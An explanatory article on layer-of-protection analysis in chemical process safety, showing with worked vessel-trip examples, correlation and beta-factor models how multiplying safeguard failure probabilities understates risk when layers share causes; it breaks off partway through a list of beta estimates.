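# Error from multiplying protection layer failure probabilities when layers share causes

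## How does layer-of-protection analysis turn separate safeguards into one risk figure?

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified method for estimating how often a given accident will happen at a chemical plant, refinery or similar site. An analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the event that would start the accident by each of the probabilities that a safeguard fails to stop it. The product is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. In real plants they may share a sensor, a power supply, a maintenance crew or a test date, and then the accident will usually be more frequent than calculated.

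### Origins and uses

A chemical process usually has several layers of safeguards, such as a control system that holds temperature and pressure in their normal range, alarms that call an operator, automatic shutdowns, relief valves, and dikes around the tanks. For a long time companies had no agreed way to decide how many were enough. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the method's textbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), they sometimes decided based on subjective arguments and emotional appeals, and occasionally on "the loudness or persistence of an individual". The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) founded CCPS in 1985 in response to major accidents.

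In 1993 CCPS suggested an early form of LOPA in its guidelines on plant automation, for deciding how reliable an automatic shutdown has to be, and several companies developed the idea separately. Dowell and Bridges write in *LOPA Performed when and by whom* that they introduced it in the mid-1990s, Dowell at Rohm and Haas and Bridges at ARCO Chemical and the consultancy JBF Associates. Companies presented their versions at a CCPS conference in Atlanta in October 1997, where the participants agreed that someone should write the method down. CCPS assembled a team from a dozen firms in 1998, and the resulting book came out in 2001.

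Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recall that early standards for automatic shutdowns would have demanded a minimum reliability for any given consequence, with little regard for the plant's other safeguards. One reason some of LOPA's originators wanted the method was to show that those safeguards already provided the protection needed.

The standards call such a shutdown a safety instrumented function, or trip for short. It consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element, usually a valve, which together bring the process to a safe state. Its quality is measured by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the probability that it does not work when the plant needs it. The PFD is an average over time, because a trip can fail silently and stay failed until a demand or a periodic proof test reveals the fault. The standards sort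 trips into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average PFD. For trips that face less than one demand a year, *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the bands as 0.1 to 0.01 for SIL 1, 0.01 to 0.001 for SIL 2, and so on by factors of ten down to 0.00001 at the bottom of SIL 4. A higher SIL also brings stricter requirements for hardware, software and working procedures, which cost money to meet.

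Setting the SIL is still the main use of LOPA. Companies also use it to identify the equipment and operator actions that safety depends on, so that they can focus testing and training there. *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry* (Kazarians and Busby, 2018) reports that California requires its refineries to perform LOPA or something similar. Bridges and colleagues think that engineers have probably performed several million of these analyses. They had expected people to apply the method to 1 to 5 percent of the accident scenarios found in a hazard review, but some of their clients insist on applying it to all of them.

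### One scenario, step by step

LOPA starts from hazards that a team has already identified, usually in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In that study, the team works through the plant section by section and asks what would follow from no flow, too much pressure, reverse flow and so on. The LOPA analyst then takes one cause and one consequence from the study and treats the pair as a separate scenario.

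Suppose a pressure regulator can fail and let pressure in a vessel rise until the vessel bursts, killing several people nearby. Before any calculation, the company's management must decide how often it would tolerate such an event. In Kazarians and Busby's example scale, the limit for multiple fatalities is 1 in 100,000 per year. The limit rises tenfold for each milder category of harm, up to 1 in 10 per year for a first-aid injury.

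The failed regulator is the initiating event, the failure or error that starts the scenario. Kazarians and Busby list its frequency as 0.1 per year, or once in ten years. Large companies issue standard lists of such values, and an analyst has to justify using a different one.

Next come the safeguards. AIChE defines an independent protection layer (IPL) as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario from reaching its consequence, independent of the initiating event and of the action of any other layer. Independence heads a list of seven criteria. The layer must also be able to prevent the accident by itself and in time, for instance, and the site must be able to test it and to control changes to it. The vessel has three layers that, on paper, pass:

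- an alarm with an operator who responds to it, PFD 0.1
- trip 1, PFD 0.01
- trip 2, PFD 0.01

The alarm's PFD is the usual value for a human response to an abnormal condition. The trips' PFD of 0.01 needs more justification, because Kazarians and Busby list 0.1 for an ordinary safety interlock. A PFD of 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen assigns such cases to the stricter level, so both trips are SIL 2.

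All these numbers are powers of ten by design, so if the records for a layer suggest a PFD of 0.07, the analyst writes 0.1. The value must also cover everything that could stop the layer from working, including human error. Bridges and colleagues cite company studies in which relief valves had a PFD of 0.001 to 0.02, while the probability that someone had left the adjacent isolation valve closed was 0.01 to 0.04, so the layer's PFD can depend mainly on whether the isolation valve is open.

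Some analysts also include factors such as the probability that a leak ignites or that someone is nearby. The vessel example sets all of these to 1, so the only remaining step is to multiply the figures together.

| Step | Value | Frequency of the scenario getting past this step |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | 0.1 per year | 0.1 per year |
| Alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | 0.01 per year |
| Trip 1 fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 per year |
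| Trip 2 fails | 0.01 | 0.000001 per year |

The result is one accident per million years, a tenth of the target frequency. Analysts often add the exponents instead of multiplying (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6), and Bridges and colleagues complain about companies that buy software for this arithmetic.

The same arithmetic can be worked backwards from a target frequency to set the SIL. With the alarm alone, the vessel would burst once in a hundred years. The target frequency is a thousand times lower, so the automatic protection needs a combined PFD of 0.001 or better. One very good trip could achieve that, and so could two ordinary ones. If trips 1 and 2 each fail once in 100 demands, multiplying their PFDs gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands. Lundteigen works a similar case, in which the plant must cut a frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single SIL 3 trip would do it, and so would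 a SIL 2 trip with a PFD of 0.01 combined with another kind of safety system with a PFD of 0.05. Using two modest layers instead of one excellent layer is attractive, but it works only if the two are independent.

### What the multiplication assumes

Independence here has an exact meaning. Trip 2 is independent of trip 1 if it fails as often when trip 1 has failed as it does otherwise:

P(trip 2 fails | trip 1 has failed) = P(trip 2 fails)

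The vertical bar reads "given that". To see where the condition enters, write I for the initiating event and A, T1 and T2 for the failures of the alarm layer and the two trips. Whatever the layers are like, the accident frequency is

f(accident) = f(I) × P(A | I) × P(T1 | I and A) × P(T2 | I, A and T1)

This formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. LOPA replaces its last three terms with P(A), P(T1) and P(T2), the PFDs from the list. This is valid if each layer's PFD stays the same whatever has already gone wrong, including the initiating event. Comparing the layers two at a time is not enough, because trip 2's PFD must still be 0.01 when the regulator, the alarm and trip 1 have all failed.

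Out of a million regulator failures, the alarm and its operator would miss 100,000. Trip 1 would fail in 1,000 of those, and trip 2 in 10 of the 1,000. At one regulator failure per decade, that is 10 accidents in ten million years, as before. But the 1 percent for trip 2 is an average over all its demands, and the multiplication applies it to 1,000 unusual ones, in which two other safeguards have already failed. If whatever caused those failures also makes trip 2 more likely to fail, more than 10 of the 1,000 will end in an accident, and the accident frequency will rise in proportion.

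An example from Bridges and colleagues has the same structure, though one of its factors is the weather rather than a safeguard. An electric heater keeps a water pipe in Houston from freezing, and its power supply fails once a year. The city has about one week of frost a year, so the probability of frost at any given time is about 0.02. Multiplying the two gives one frozen pipe every fifty years. But frost causes some power failures. If it causes the yearly failure in this example, the probability of frost given a power failure is 1, and the pipe freezes every year.

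Multiplying the failure probabilities requires more independence between layers than the absence of shared parts, which is what engineers tend to check for on the drawings. Under the consultancy Primatech's test, a layer must be independent of the initiating event and its consequences, of the components of every layer already counted, and of the conditions that made another layer fail. Two trips with no parts in common may still not meet the last requirement.

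### The no-credit rule

LOPA has no step for estimating how dependent two layers are. A safeguard that does not meet the independence criterion is not an IPL, so the analyst leaves it out of the product, which has the same effect as giving it a PFD of 1. If trips 1 and 2 read the same pressure transmitter, the analyst may count only one of them. The result then becomes 1 in 10,000 per year, and the vessel misses its target by a factor of ten. The uncounted trip may still reduce the risk, but a company that wants credit for that reduction has to use a fuller model than LOPA.

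Several standing rules apply this principle to common cases:

- An analyst may not count the same work group twice in one scenario. A second operator on the same shift does not make a second layer.
- The ordinary control system can earn a PFD of 0.1 at best, according to Lundteigen, and nothing at all if its own failure started the scenario.
- Two loops in one control system count separately only under strict conditions. Dowell and Bridges (2015), in *More Issues with LOPA*, refer readers to a chapter of the 2001 book for these; the 2026 paper spells them out as separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and final elements. The loops may share only the backplane, the board that connects the cards.

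LOPA uses a yes-or-no test of whether layers are independent instead of calculating how dependent they are. The published description of CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* places the method between a purely qualitative hazard review and a traditional, expensive quantitative risk analysis, and credits simplifying rules for that position. The companies that developed LOPA wanted a screening tool that would spare most scenarios the full analysis and give consistent judgements across an organisation. Calculating dependence would have worked against both aims, because it needs a model of how the layers interact and data on how often they fail together, which few sites have. A yes-or-no test needs one analyst with access to the drawings and to people who know the plant. Bridges and colleagues estimate that LOPA takes a tenth of the time of a full analysis, and state that its simple mathematics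 is valid only if users follow the rules.

A wrong yes on a yes-or-no test of independence can cause a large error. A layer that passes gets its full factor of 10 or 100 even if the analyst missed a dependence or judged it too slight to matter, and the worksheet looks the same either way. Bridges and colleagues say, from their experience as consultants rather than from a survey, that users do not often break the independence rule, at least not on purpose. But one of them has seen organisations enter a single trip, with two sensors, two valves and one logic unit, as two separate trips with a sensor and a valve each. This lowers the calculated PFD because the calculation no longer accounts for the shared logic unit or for causes that could disable both sensors or both valves. The correct entry is one trip with some duplication inside it.

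The usual PFD values are more conservative for redundant devices within one layer. Kazarians and Busby say the joint PFD of such devices should include common-cause failures, and they list 0.01 for one spring-operated relief valve and 0.001 for a pair. Multiplication would have given 0.0001 for the pair. They do not explain the difference, but it is consistent with an allowance for common-cause failures. Trips 1 and 2 get no such allowance because the analyst has entered them as two layers.

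Bridges and colleagues would reject the vessel's figure of one in a million in any case. They consider a calculated frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year meaningless, because errors by the same operators and maintenance staff very likely outweigh everything else at that level.

The independence assumption can fail in four ways. Two layers may share a component, such as a transmitter or a logic unit, so that one fault disables both. A single cause may affect separate components, as when one technician miscalibrates the sensors of both trips. The cause that starts the scenario may also disable a layer, as when a power cut upsets the process and silences the alarm. Finally, the layers may be tested at the same time. Hidden faults accumulate between proof tests, so if a crew always tests two trips on the same day, both are most likely to be out of order just before the next test, even when they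 share no parts or causes of failure.

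## How much can a small dependence change the product?

Each of the vessel's two trips fails on 100 of 10,000 demands. If the trips are independent, both fail on only one of those demands. If both fail on ten instead, each trip still fails 100 times, so its PFD is still 0.01 and its test record looks the same. But the vessel bursts once in 100,000 years instead of once in a million, which eliminates the whole margin below the target frequency.

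The understatement factor measures this error. For any two layers A and B, it is the true probability that both fail, divided by the figure that multiplication gives:

understatement factor = P(A and B both fail) / [P(A fails) × P(B fails)]

The top line equals P(A fails) × P(B fails | A has failed), by the definition of conditional probability. P(A fails) then cancels, which leaves

understatement factor = P(B fails | A has failed) / P(B fails)

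In the example, trip 2 fails on 10 of the 100 demands on which trip 1 has failed, so the factor is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. Swapping A and B gives the same factor. A factor of 1 means the failures are independent, and a factor below 1 means that multiplying the probabilities overstates the risk. If the alarm layer fails independently of both trips, the accident frequency rises by the same factor.

### The largest possible error

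Two layers cannot fail together more often than the better one fails at all. In a report for Sandia National Laboratories, a US research centre, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, set out the limits that hold whatever the dependence. With a and b for the two PFDs,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

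P(both fail) is a times a conditional probability. Since that conditional probability is at most 1, P(both fail) cannot exceed a, and by the same argument it cannot exceed b. The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one layer fails, a + b − P(both fail), cannot exceed 1, so P(both fail) must be at least a + b − 1. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter limits are possible without information about the dependence.

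The probability that both trips fail together must be between 0 and 0.01, and multiplication gives 0.0001. Multiplication can therefore understate this probability by a factor of at most 100. For any pair of layers, the largest possible factor is 1 divided by the higher of the two PFDs.

At the upper limit, the second trip adds no protection, and the vessel bursts once in 10,000 years. LOPA's no-credit rule gives the same figure for two trips that share a transmitter, so applying it amounts to assuming the worst possible dependence.

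Three or more layers also cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. For the alarm and both trips, the probability that all three fail is again at most 0.01. The product is 0.00001, so it can understate that probability by a factor of up to 1,000. At that limit, the accident frequency would be once in a thousand years, a hundred times the target. This would require the trips always to fail together, and only on demands that the operator had also missed.

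These ceilings assume that each PFD is correct for demands that begin with a failed regulator. If the initiating event also disables a layer, as a power cut may, the listed PFD is too low, and so is any ceiling calculated from it.

An engineer often knows little about the dependence except its direction. Ferson and colleagues suggest that components with similar manufacture and repair histories might only be positively dependent, meaning that they fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The lower limit on the trips' joint failure probability then rises from 0 to the product, 0.0001, but the understatement factor could still be anything from 1 to 100.

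### What a correlation of 0.05 does

To place a pair of layers within that range, Ferson and colleagues describe a correlation between failure events. Keep a column of figures for each trip, and for every demand write 1 if the trip failed and 0 if it worked. The correlation r between the failures is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns. The average of a column is the trip's PFD, a, and its variance is a(1 − a). Putting these into the standard formula for a correlation and rearranging gives

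P(both fail) = ab + r × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

With both PFDs at 0.01, the square root is 0.0099. A correlation of 0.05 gives 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0099 = 0.000595, or 5.95 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 from the product. That correlation, which would be considered negligible in most statistical work, makes the accident almost six times as frequent, about once in 168,000 years. A correlation of 0.09 would use up the vessel's entire safety margin.

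The coefficient is also easy to misread, because it cannot always reach 1. Ferson and colleagues give an example with event probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, for which r can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831. For the alarm layer and one trip, with PFDs of 0.1 and 0.01, the highest possible value is about 0.30. At that value, the trip never fails unless the alarm layer has failed as well, even though 0.30 looks like a weak correlation.

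The joint probability also depends on how correlation is defined. In Ferson and colleagues' example, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of 0.101 under the formula above but 0.0695 under the Frank model. Anyone who takes a correlation from the literature has to check which definition it uses.

### Conditions that affect both layers

Two trips with no parts in common can easily have a correlation of about 0.05. Suppose that on 95 percent of demands both are in good repair and have a PFD of 0.005. The other 5 percent come after a period of poor maintenance, when the PFD of each is 0.105. The average PFD is still 0.01 (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.105). Suppose also that in either state of repair the trips fail independently, so that multiplication is correct within each state:

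- good repair: 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025
- poor repair: 0.105 × 0.105 = 0.011025

Weighting these by 95 and 5 percent gives a joint failure probability of 0.000575, which is 5.75 times the product of the averages. About 96 percent of the joint failures occur in the 5 percent of demands made when the trips are in poor repair.

The general rule behind this example applies to any condition that changes from one demand to the next, such as the time since the last proof test, the state of maintenance or the kind of demand. Let a and b now vary with the condition. Their covariance is the average of

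(a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)

Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term leaves the mean of ab minus the product of the two means. Therefore

mean of (a × b) = (mean of a) × (mean of b) + covariance of a and b

In the example, 0.000575 = 0.0001 + 0.000475, and LOPA uses only the first term on the right. The identity is exact for any two varying quantities, but the left side equals the probability that both layers fail only if the layers fail independently under any given condition. A shared transmitter would add joint failures not included in the 0.000575.

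The covariance is positive when conditions that make one layer more likely to fail tend to do the same to the other. Most of the conditions that matter on a plant work this way. Ferson and colleagues mention components that come from a single vendor, have the same inspection and repair history, or go through the same fire. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, considers the people at the worksite the most common factor that supposedly independent layers share. When two layers are of the same type and respond to every condition alike, their covariance equals the variance of their common PFD, so it cannot be negative.

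To protect critical systems, software engineers have had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions would fail independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which such programs fail together more often than independent ones would, unless all demands are equally difficult. Some demands are harder than others, so a program is more likely to fail on them whoever wrote it. The probability that two programs both fail is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of the difficulty across demands.

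Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with invented numbers. Every program handles 99 percent of the demands correctly. On the rest, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the demand. Averaged over all demands, a program fails with probability 0.0058, so multiplication would give a probability of 0.0000336 that two programs both fail. The true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. If the first program has failed, the demand must have been one of the difficult 1 percent, and the second program then fails with probability 0.64.

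Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that found this kind of dependence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions.

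### When multiplication overstates the risk

A negative covariance requires a condition that makes one layer worse and the other better. Suppose the narrow pipe leading to trip 1's pressure sensor tends to freeze in winter, while trip 2's electronics tend to overheat in summer. Trip 1 has a PFD of 0.018 in winter and 0.002 in summer, and trip 2 has a PFD of 0.002 in winter and 0.018 in summer. If half the demands come in each season, both average 0.01. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0001, but the joint failure probability in either season is 0.018 × 0.002 = 0.000036, so the product overstates the risk by a factor of almost three.

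Ferson and colleagues give another case, caused by wear. If one of two redundant systems always responds first to a certain kind of demand, it wears faster than its partner, and the two may fail together less often than independent systems would.

Engineers can also aim for this effect. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the software model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages. A task that is hard with one method may be easy with the other, and the covariance can then be negative. However, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* treats a zero or positive covariance as more likely.

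The possible gain is small in any case, because the product is already so close to zero that it can overestimate the probability of joint failure only slightly but can underestimate it by much more. Compared with independent trips, trips that never failed together would mean one fewer accident per million years at the vessel, while perfectly dependent trips would mean 99 more.

### Better layers and more layers

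The correlation formula also shows what happens when a company buys better trips. If both have the same PFD, p, the understatement factor is 1 + r(1 − p)/p. For small p this is roughly 1 + r/p, so a correlation is only small if it is small compared with the PFD. With r at 0.05 throughout:

| PFD of each trip | Product | True joint probability | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0145 | 1.45 |
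| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000595 | 5.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000051 | 51 |

Multiplying the PFDs suggests that replacing two trips of PFD 0.01 with two of PFD 0.001 makes joint failure a hundred times rarer. With a correlation r of 0.05, it becomes about twelve times rarer. The improvement may be even smaller, because r might not stay at 0.05. If the better trips have fewer faults of their own but are exposed to the same shared causes, a larger fraction of their remaining failures (the beta factor) will affect both, and r will rise.

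Adding layers has a similar effect. In the maintenance example, suppose the poor upkeep also affects the alarm layer, giving it a PFD of 0.29 in bad periods and 0.09 otherwise, so its average is still 0.1. The three layers now fail together with a probability of 0.000162 instead of 0.00001, and the understatement factor rises from 5.75 to 16.2. The vessel bursts about once in 62,000 years, which is too often to meet its target.

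With three or more layers, the correlation between each pair no longer settles how often all of them fail together, so the analyst needs a model of the whole group. For software versions, Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the beta-binomial distribution. It treats the failure probability as varying from demand to demand along a smooth curve, where the maintenance example had only two states. Applied to identical trips with an average PFD of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.05 between any two, it gives these results:

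| Number of trips | Product | Probability that all fail | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.95 in 10,000 | 5.95 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 62 in a million | 62 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 900 in 100 million | 900 |

Each failure makes it more likely that the demand has come at a bad time for all the trips. The second trip fails on 6 percent of the demands on which the first fails, the third on 10 percent of those on which the first two fail, and the fourth on 14.5 percent of those on which the first three fail. Multiplication assumes 1 percent at every step. Adding a third trip still makes the vessel safer by a factor of about ten, and adding a fourth by about seven, but the worksheet shows a factor of a hundred for each.

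### A comparison on event trees

Mott, Kivistik and colleagues examined the same error in *Comparing conditional probabilities and statistical independence in layers of protection analysis* (*Process Safety Progress*, 2021). They used event trees, diagrams that branch at each safeguard into success and failure, to calculate the probability of disaster in three cases, once as if all events were independent and once with conditional probabilities. The first case had an alarm and an operator. The other two had a chemical reactor, an operator and a growing number of protection layers. According to their 2021 conference poster, *Quantifying the Conditional Dependencies between Layers of Protections in Event Tree Analysis*, they drew the input probabilities for the reactor cases at random in computer simulations so that the outcome would not depend on one choice of values.

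In most of the scenarios, assuming independence gave a lower probability of disaster than the conditional calculation. Mott and colleagues warn that engineers who assume independence may install fewer layers than the process needs. *Conditional Dependence of Individual Events and Outcome Probabilities in Chemical Processes* (Mott, 2020), an earlier thesis on the same approach, concludes that accurate figures require conditional probabilities whatever the number of layers.

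An operator who relies on an alarm will hardly ever act if it stays silent, so the probability that the operator fails, given that the alarm has failed, is close to 1. LOPA counts the two as a single layer, which avoids the mistake of treating their failures as independent.

The study is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size at a working plant. Random inputs can show that the result isn't limited to a few chosen values, but measuring how strongly real layers depend on each other would require plant records.

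## What does a beta factor say about the best that coupled layers can achieve?

Reliability engineers usually describe dependence with a beta factor, β, rather than a correlation. β is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its partners because of a shared cause. An engineer can estimate it from maintenance records by counting how many failures occurred singly and how many in groups. β also limits what redundancy can achieve, because two layers that share a cause of failure will fail together at least as often as that cause disables them, however reliable they are otherwise.

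Karl Fleming of General Atomic, a US reactor company, proposed the beta-factor model for nuclear plants in the mid-1970s, and the process industry later adopted it. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) report in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that IEC 61508, the international standard for automatic safety systems, requires reliability calculations to include common-cause failures. This requirement covers duplicated parts inside one trip, but LOPA does not account for common-cause failures between trips.

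### Two ways to lose both trips

Let λ be the rate at which one of the vessel's trips develops hidden dangerous faults. In *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026), Lundteigen splits this rate into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers faults that affect only that trip, and the second covers causes that disable both trips at once. If β is 5 percent, one failure in twenty also disables the other trip.

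A hidden fault lasts half a test interval on average, so a trip's PFD is roughly λ times half the interval. Because the PFD is proportional to λ, it splits in the same way. A trip with PFD p is out of order through a fault of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and through a shared cause with probability βp. Both trips can then fail in two ways:

- each has a fault of its own, with probability (1 − β)p × (1 − β)p
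- a shared cause has disabled both, with probability βp

Adding these gives

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The sum counts some demands twice, those on which both things have happened, but they are too rare to matter. For the vessel's trips, with p at 0.01, the results are:

| β | Probability that both trips fail | Understatement factor | Vessel bursts once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1,000,000 years |
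| 1% | 0.000198 | 2.0 | 505,000 years |
| 2% | 0.000296 | 3.0 | 338,000 years |
| 5% | 0.000590 | 5.9 | 169,000 years |
| 10% | 0.001081 | 10.8 | 93,000 years |

The company tolerates one burst in 100,000 years, so the vessel misses its target once β exceeds about 9.2 percent. These factors are close to those for a correlation of the same size, because β and the correlation r are almost equal for two identical layers with small PFDs.

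### The floor

The first term in the formula is a square, so it cannot be negative, and the joint failure probability is at least βp. With β at 5 percent, this minimum is 0.0005 for the two trips, five times the product of their PFDs. Their joint failure probability, 0.00059, is close to that minimum.

Suppose the company removes every fault that affects only one trip but leaves the shared causes as they are. Each trip's PFD falls by a factor of 20, from 0.01 to 0.0005, so the product of the two PFDs on a LOPA worksheet becomes 400 times smaller. The true joint failure probability falls by only about 15 percent, from 0.00059 to 0.0005. All the remaining failures are joint ones, so β is now 100 percent.

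Engineers have to address the shared causes to lower the floor. Hauge and colleagues separate the root cause of a joint failure from the coupling factor, the feature that exposes several components to the same cause. If a technician miscalibrates every level transmitter on a vessel, the calibration error is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that one person calibrates them all. Better training would address that root cause. If sand is eroding the valves, a sand filter would address the root cause. Moving two pressure transmitters to different pipe sections, or having them use different measuring principles, would weaken the coupling.

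Hauge and colleagues point out that using different equipment may also lead to more mistakes, because technicians who look after more types of device work on each type less often. They expect using two measuring principles to help most with level measurement, which is difficult when densities change, and less with pressure transmitters or valves.

### When the error reaches a factor of two

Dividing the joint failure probability by the product p² gives the understatement factor directly:

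understatement factor = (1 − β)² + β/p

The first term is close to 1 for any realistic β, so the error depends mostly on the ratio of β to the PFD:

| β | PFD 0.1 | PFD 0.01 | PFD 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 21 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 5.9 | 51 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 10.8 | 101 |

Multiplying the PFDs of two layers understates their joint failure probability by roughly a factor of two when β is about equal to the PFD of each layer. For two layers that each fail once in ten demands, that β is about 10 percent. For two layers that each fail once in a thousand demands, it is about 0.1 percent, which is lower than any value IEC 61508 offers. The standard's lowest β for sensors and valves is 1 percent, and at that value the probability that both layers fail is about 11 times the product of their PFDs.

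### A third layer under the same cause

The standard model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. Adding a third trip to the vessel then makes the first term smaller but leaves the second alone:

P(all three fail) = ((1 − β)p)³ + βp

With β at 5 percent and each PFD at 0.01, the probability that all three trips fail on demand is 0.000501, compared with 0.00059 for two trips. The third trip lowers the accident frequency by only 15 percent.

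Lundteigen gives a similar calculation for sensors that each develop one hidden dangerous fault per million hours and are tested every year. One sensor has a PFD of 0.00438. If one working sensor is enough and β is 5 percent, two sensors have a PFD of 0.000242, and three or four have a PFD of 0.000219. Without common-cause failures, adding the third sensor would have reduced the PFD by a factor of about 150.

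Lundteigen considers the assumption that a shared cause fails every device reasonable for two devices but increasingly conservative for three or more, because many shared causes would affect only some of them. PDS, a Norwegian calculation method, corrects for this by multiplying the common-cause term by a configuration factor. When only one device has to work, the factor is 1 for two devices, 0.5 for three and 0.3 for four. PDS also leaves out the small (1 − β) correction to the independent term.

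The beta-binomial distribution gives lower figures again. The table compares joint failures per million demands under the three models, for trips with a PFD of 0.01, a β of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.05.

| Number of trips | Product | Beta-binomial | PDS | Standard beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 595 | 600 | 590 |
| 3 | 1 | 62 | 251 | 501 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 9 | 150 | 500 |

The models give the same probability that two trips fail together, but their probabilities for three differ by up to a factor of eight, so data on pairs cannot show which model is right. If the shared cause is a wrong valve specification, it probably affects every valve ordered from it, and the standard model fits. The beta-binomial is more realistic for a spell of poor maintenance that only makes faults more likely. In all three models, the probability that three trips fail together is at least 60 times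 the product of their individual failure probabilities.

A shared cause is more harmful in sensor groups that have to outvote a faulty member. If two of three transmitters must agree before the trip acts, the failure of any of the three possible pairs disables it. PDS doubles the common-cause term for this arrangement, and IEC 61508 multiplies it by 1.5. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group, applies the standard's multiplier to an overpressure protection system with three transmitters and two valves. The transmitters' PFD rises from 0.000236 to 0.000344, but the whole system's rises only from 0.00129 to 0.00140. The valves contribute 0.00105 in either case, and roughly 0.0009 of that comes from their own common-cause term, with β at 10 percent.

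### Layers with different failure rates

The formula so far applies only to two layers with the same PFD. The vessel's alarm layer has a PFD of 0.1 and each trip has a PFD of 0.01, so it is unclear whether β should multiply the alarm's PFD or the trip's.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, consider a temperature transmitter and a pressure transmitter in the same area, where vibration might affect both. One option is to apply β to the geometric mean of their failure rates (the square root of their product). Lundteigen and Rausand accept this if the rates are similar. If the rates are very different, the calculated rate of joint failures can exceed the total failure rate of the more reliable component, which is impossible.

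Suppose one layer has a PFD of 0.1, another has a PFD of 0.0005, and β is 10 percent. The geometric mean of the PFDs is about 0.0071, and multiplying it by β gives 0.00071. The two layers would be more likely to fail together than the second is to fail at all, which is impossible. This happens whenever β exceeds the square root of the ratio of the lower PFD to the higher.

Lundteigen and Rausand therefore apply β to the lowest failure rate in the group. They keep the geometric mean for the independent term, where it does no harm, because squaring it simply gives back the product of the two rates. With a for the higher PFD and b for the lower, their approach gives

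P(both fail) ≈ (1 − β)² × ab + βb

Dividing the joint failure probability by ab gives the understatement factor, (1 − β)² + β/a, so the size of the error depends on the worse layer. For the alarm layer and one trip, with β at 5 percent, the joint failure probability is 0.0014 and the factor is 1.4. The geometric mean would have given a factor of 2.5. For two trips with the same β, the factor is 5.9, so dependence between the vessel's trips increases their joint failure probability by a larger factor than equal dependence between a trip and the alarm.

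Applying β to the lowest rate prevents an impossible answer but does not show that the answer is right. In this example, β means that 5 percent of the trip's failures, and therefore only 0.5 percent of the alarm layer's, coincide with a failure of the other layer. If a shared cause, such as a power supply that also feeds the alarm, accounted for most of the trip's failures, the true β would be far higher.

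### Checklists

Common-cause failures are rare, so few plants can estimate β from their own records, and many engineers estimate it from a checklist instead. Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on physical separation, use of different technologies, maturity of the design, analysis of past failures, maintenance procedures, training and control of the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for logic units or 1 to 10 percent for sensors and final elements. An earlier method, which Humphreys published in 1987, used eight factors weighted by expert judgement and could give a β as high as 30 percent.

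Hauge and colleagues criticise the IEC 61508 checklist because a single improvement seldom changes the result. The scoring method in IEC 62061, a related machinery standard, has the same weakness in Lundteigen's worked example. The equipment scores 77 points, and any score from 66 to 85 gives a β of 2 percent. Using two different technologies would add 8 points, for a total of 85, and leave β unchanged.

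The 61508 Association reports that engineers typically use the most conservative β without properly evaluating it. For sensors and valves, that would be 10 percent, but field data suggest that even this may be too low.

### SINTEF's failure records

The nuclear industry has collected the most data on common-cause failures. An international project set up in 1994 gathers these events from reactors in nine countries. According to Håkansson and Johanson's *Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book*, a group of Nordic risk analysts published a data book for nuclear plants in 2016 and a second version in 2021. The oil and gas industry had little data of its own and relied on expert judgement and nuclear figures.

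Hauge and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, tried to fill this gap using records from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from periods of three to four years, in meetings of three to five days with the facilities' specialists. They looked for dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a demand. They counted a common-cause event when similar components had failed from the same root cause and staff had found the failures in the same test or at the same time in operation.

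Turning such counts into a β involves a choice. Among 346 level transmitters, 54 had failed, 13 of them in three common-cause events that affected 9, 2 and 2 transmitters. Hauge and colleagues calculated β in three ways:

- The share of all failures that belonged to common-cause events is 13 out of 54, or 24 percent. One event with nine failures has a large effect on this figure.
- Counting every event as if it had affected only two components gives 6 out of 47, or 13 percent.
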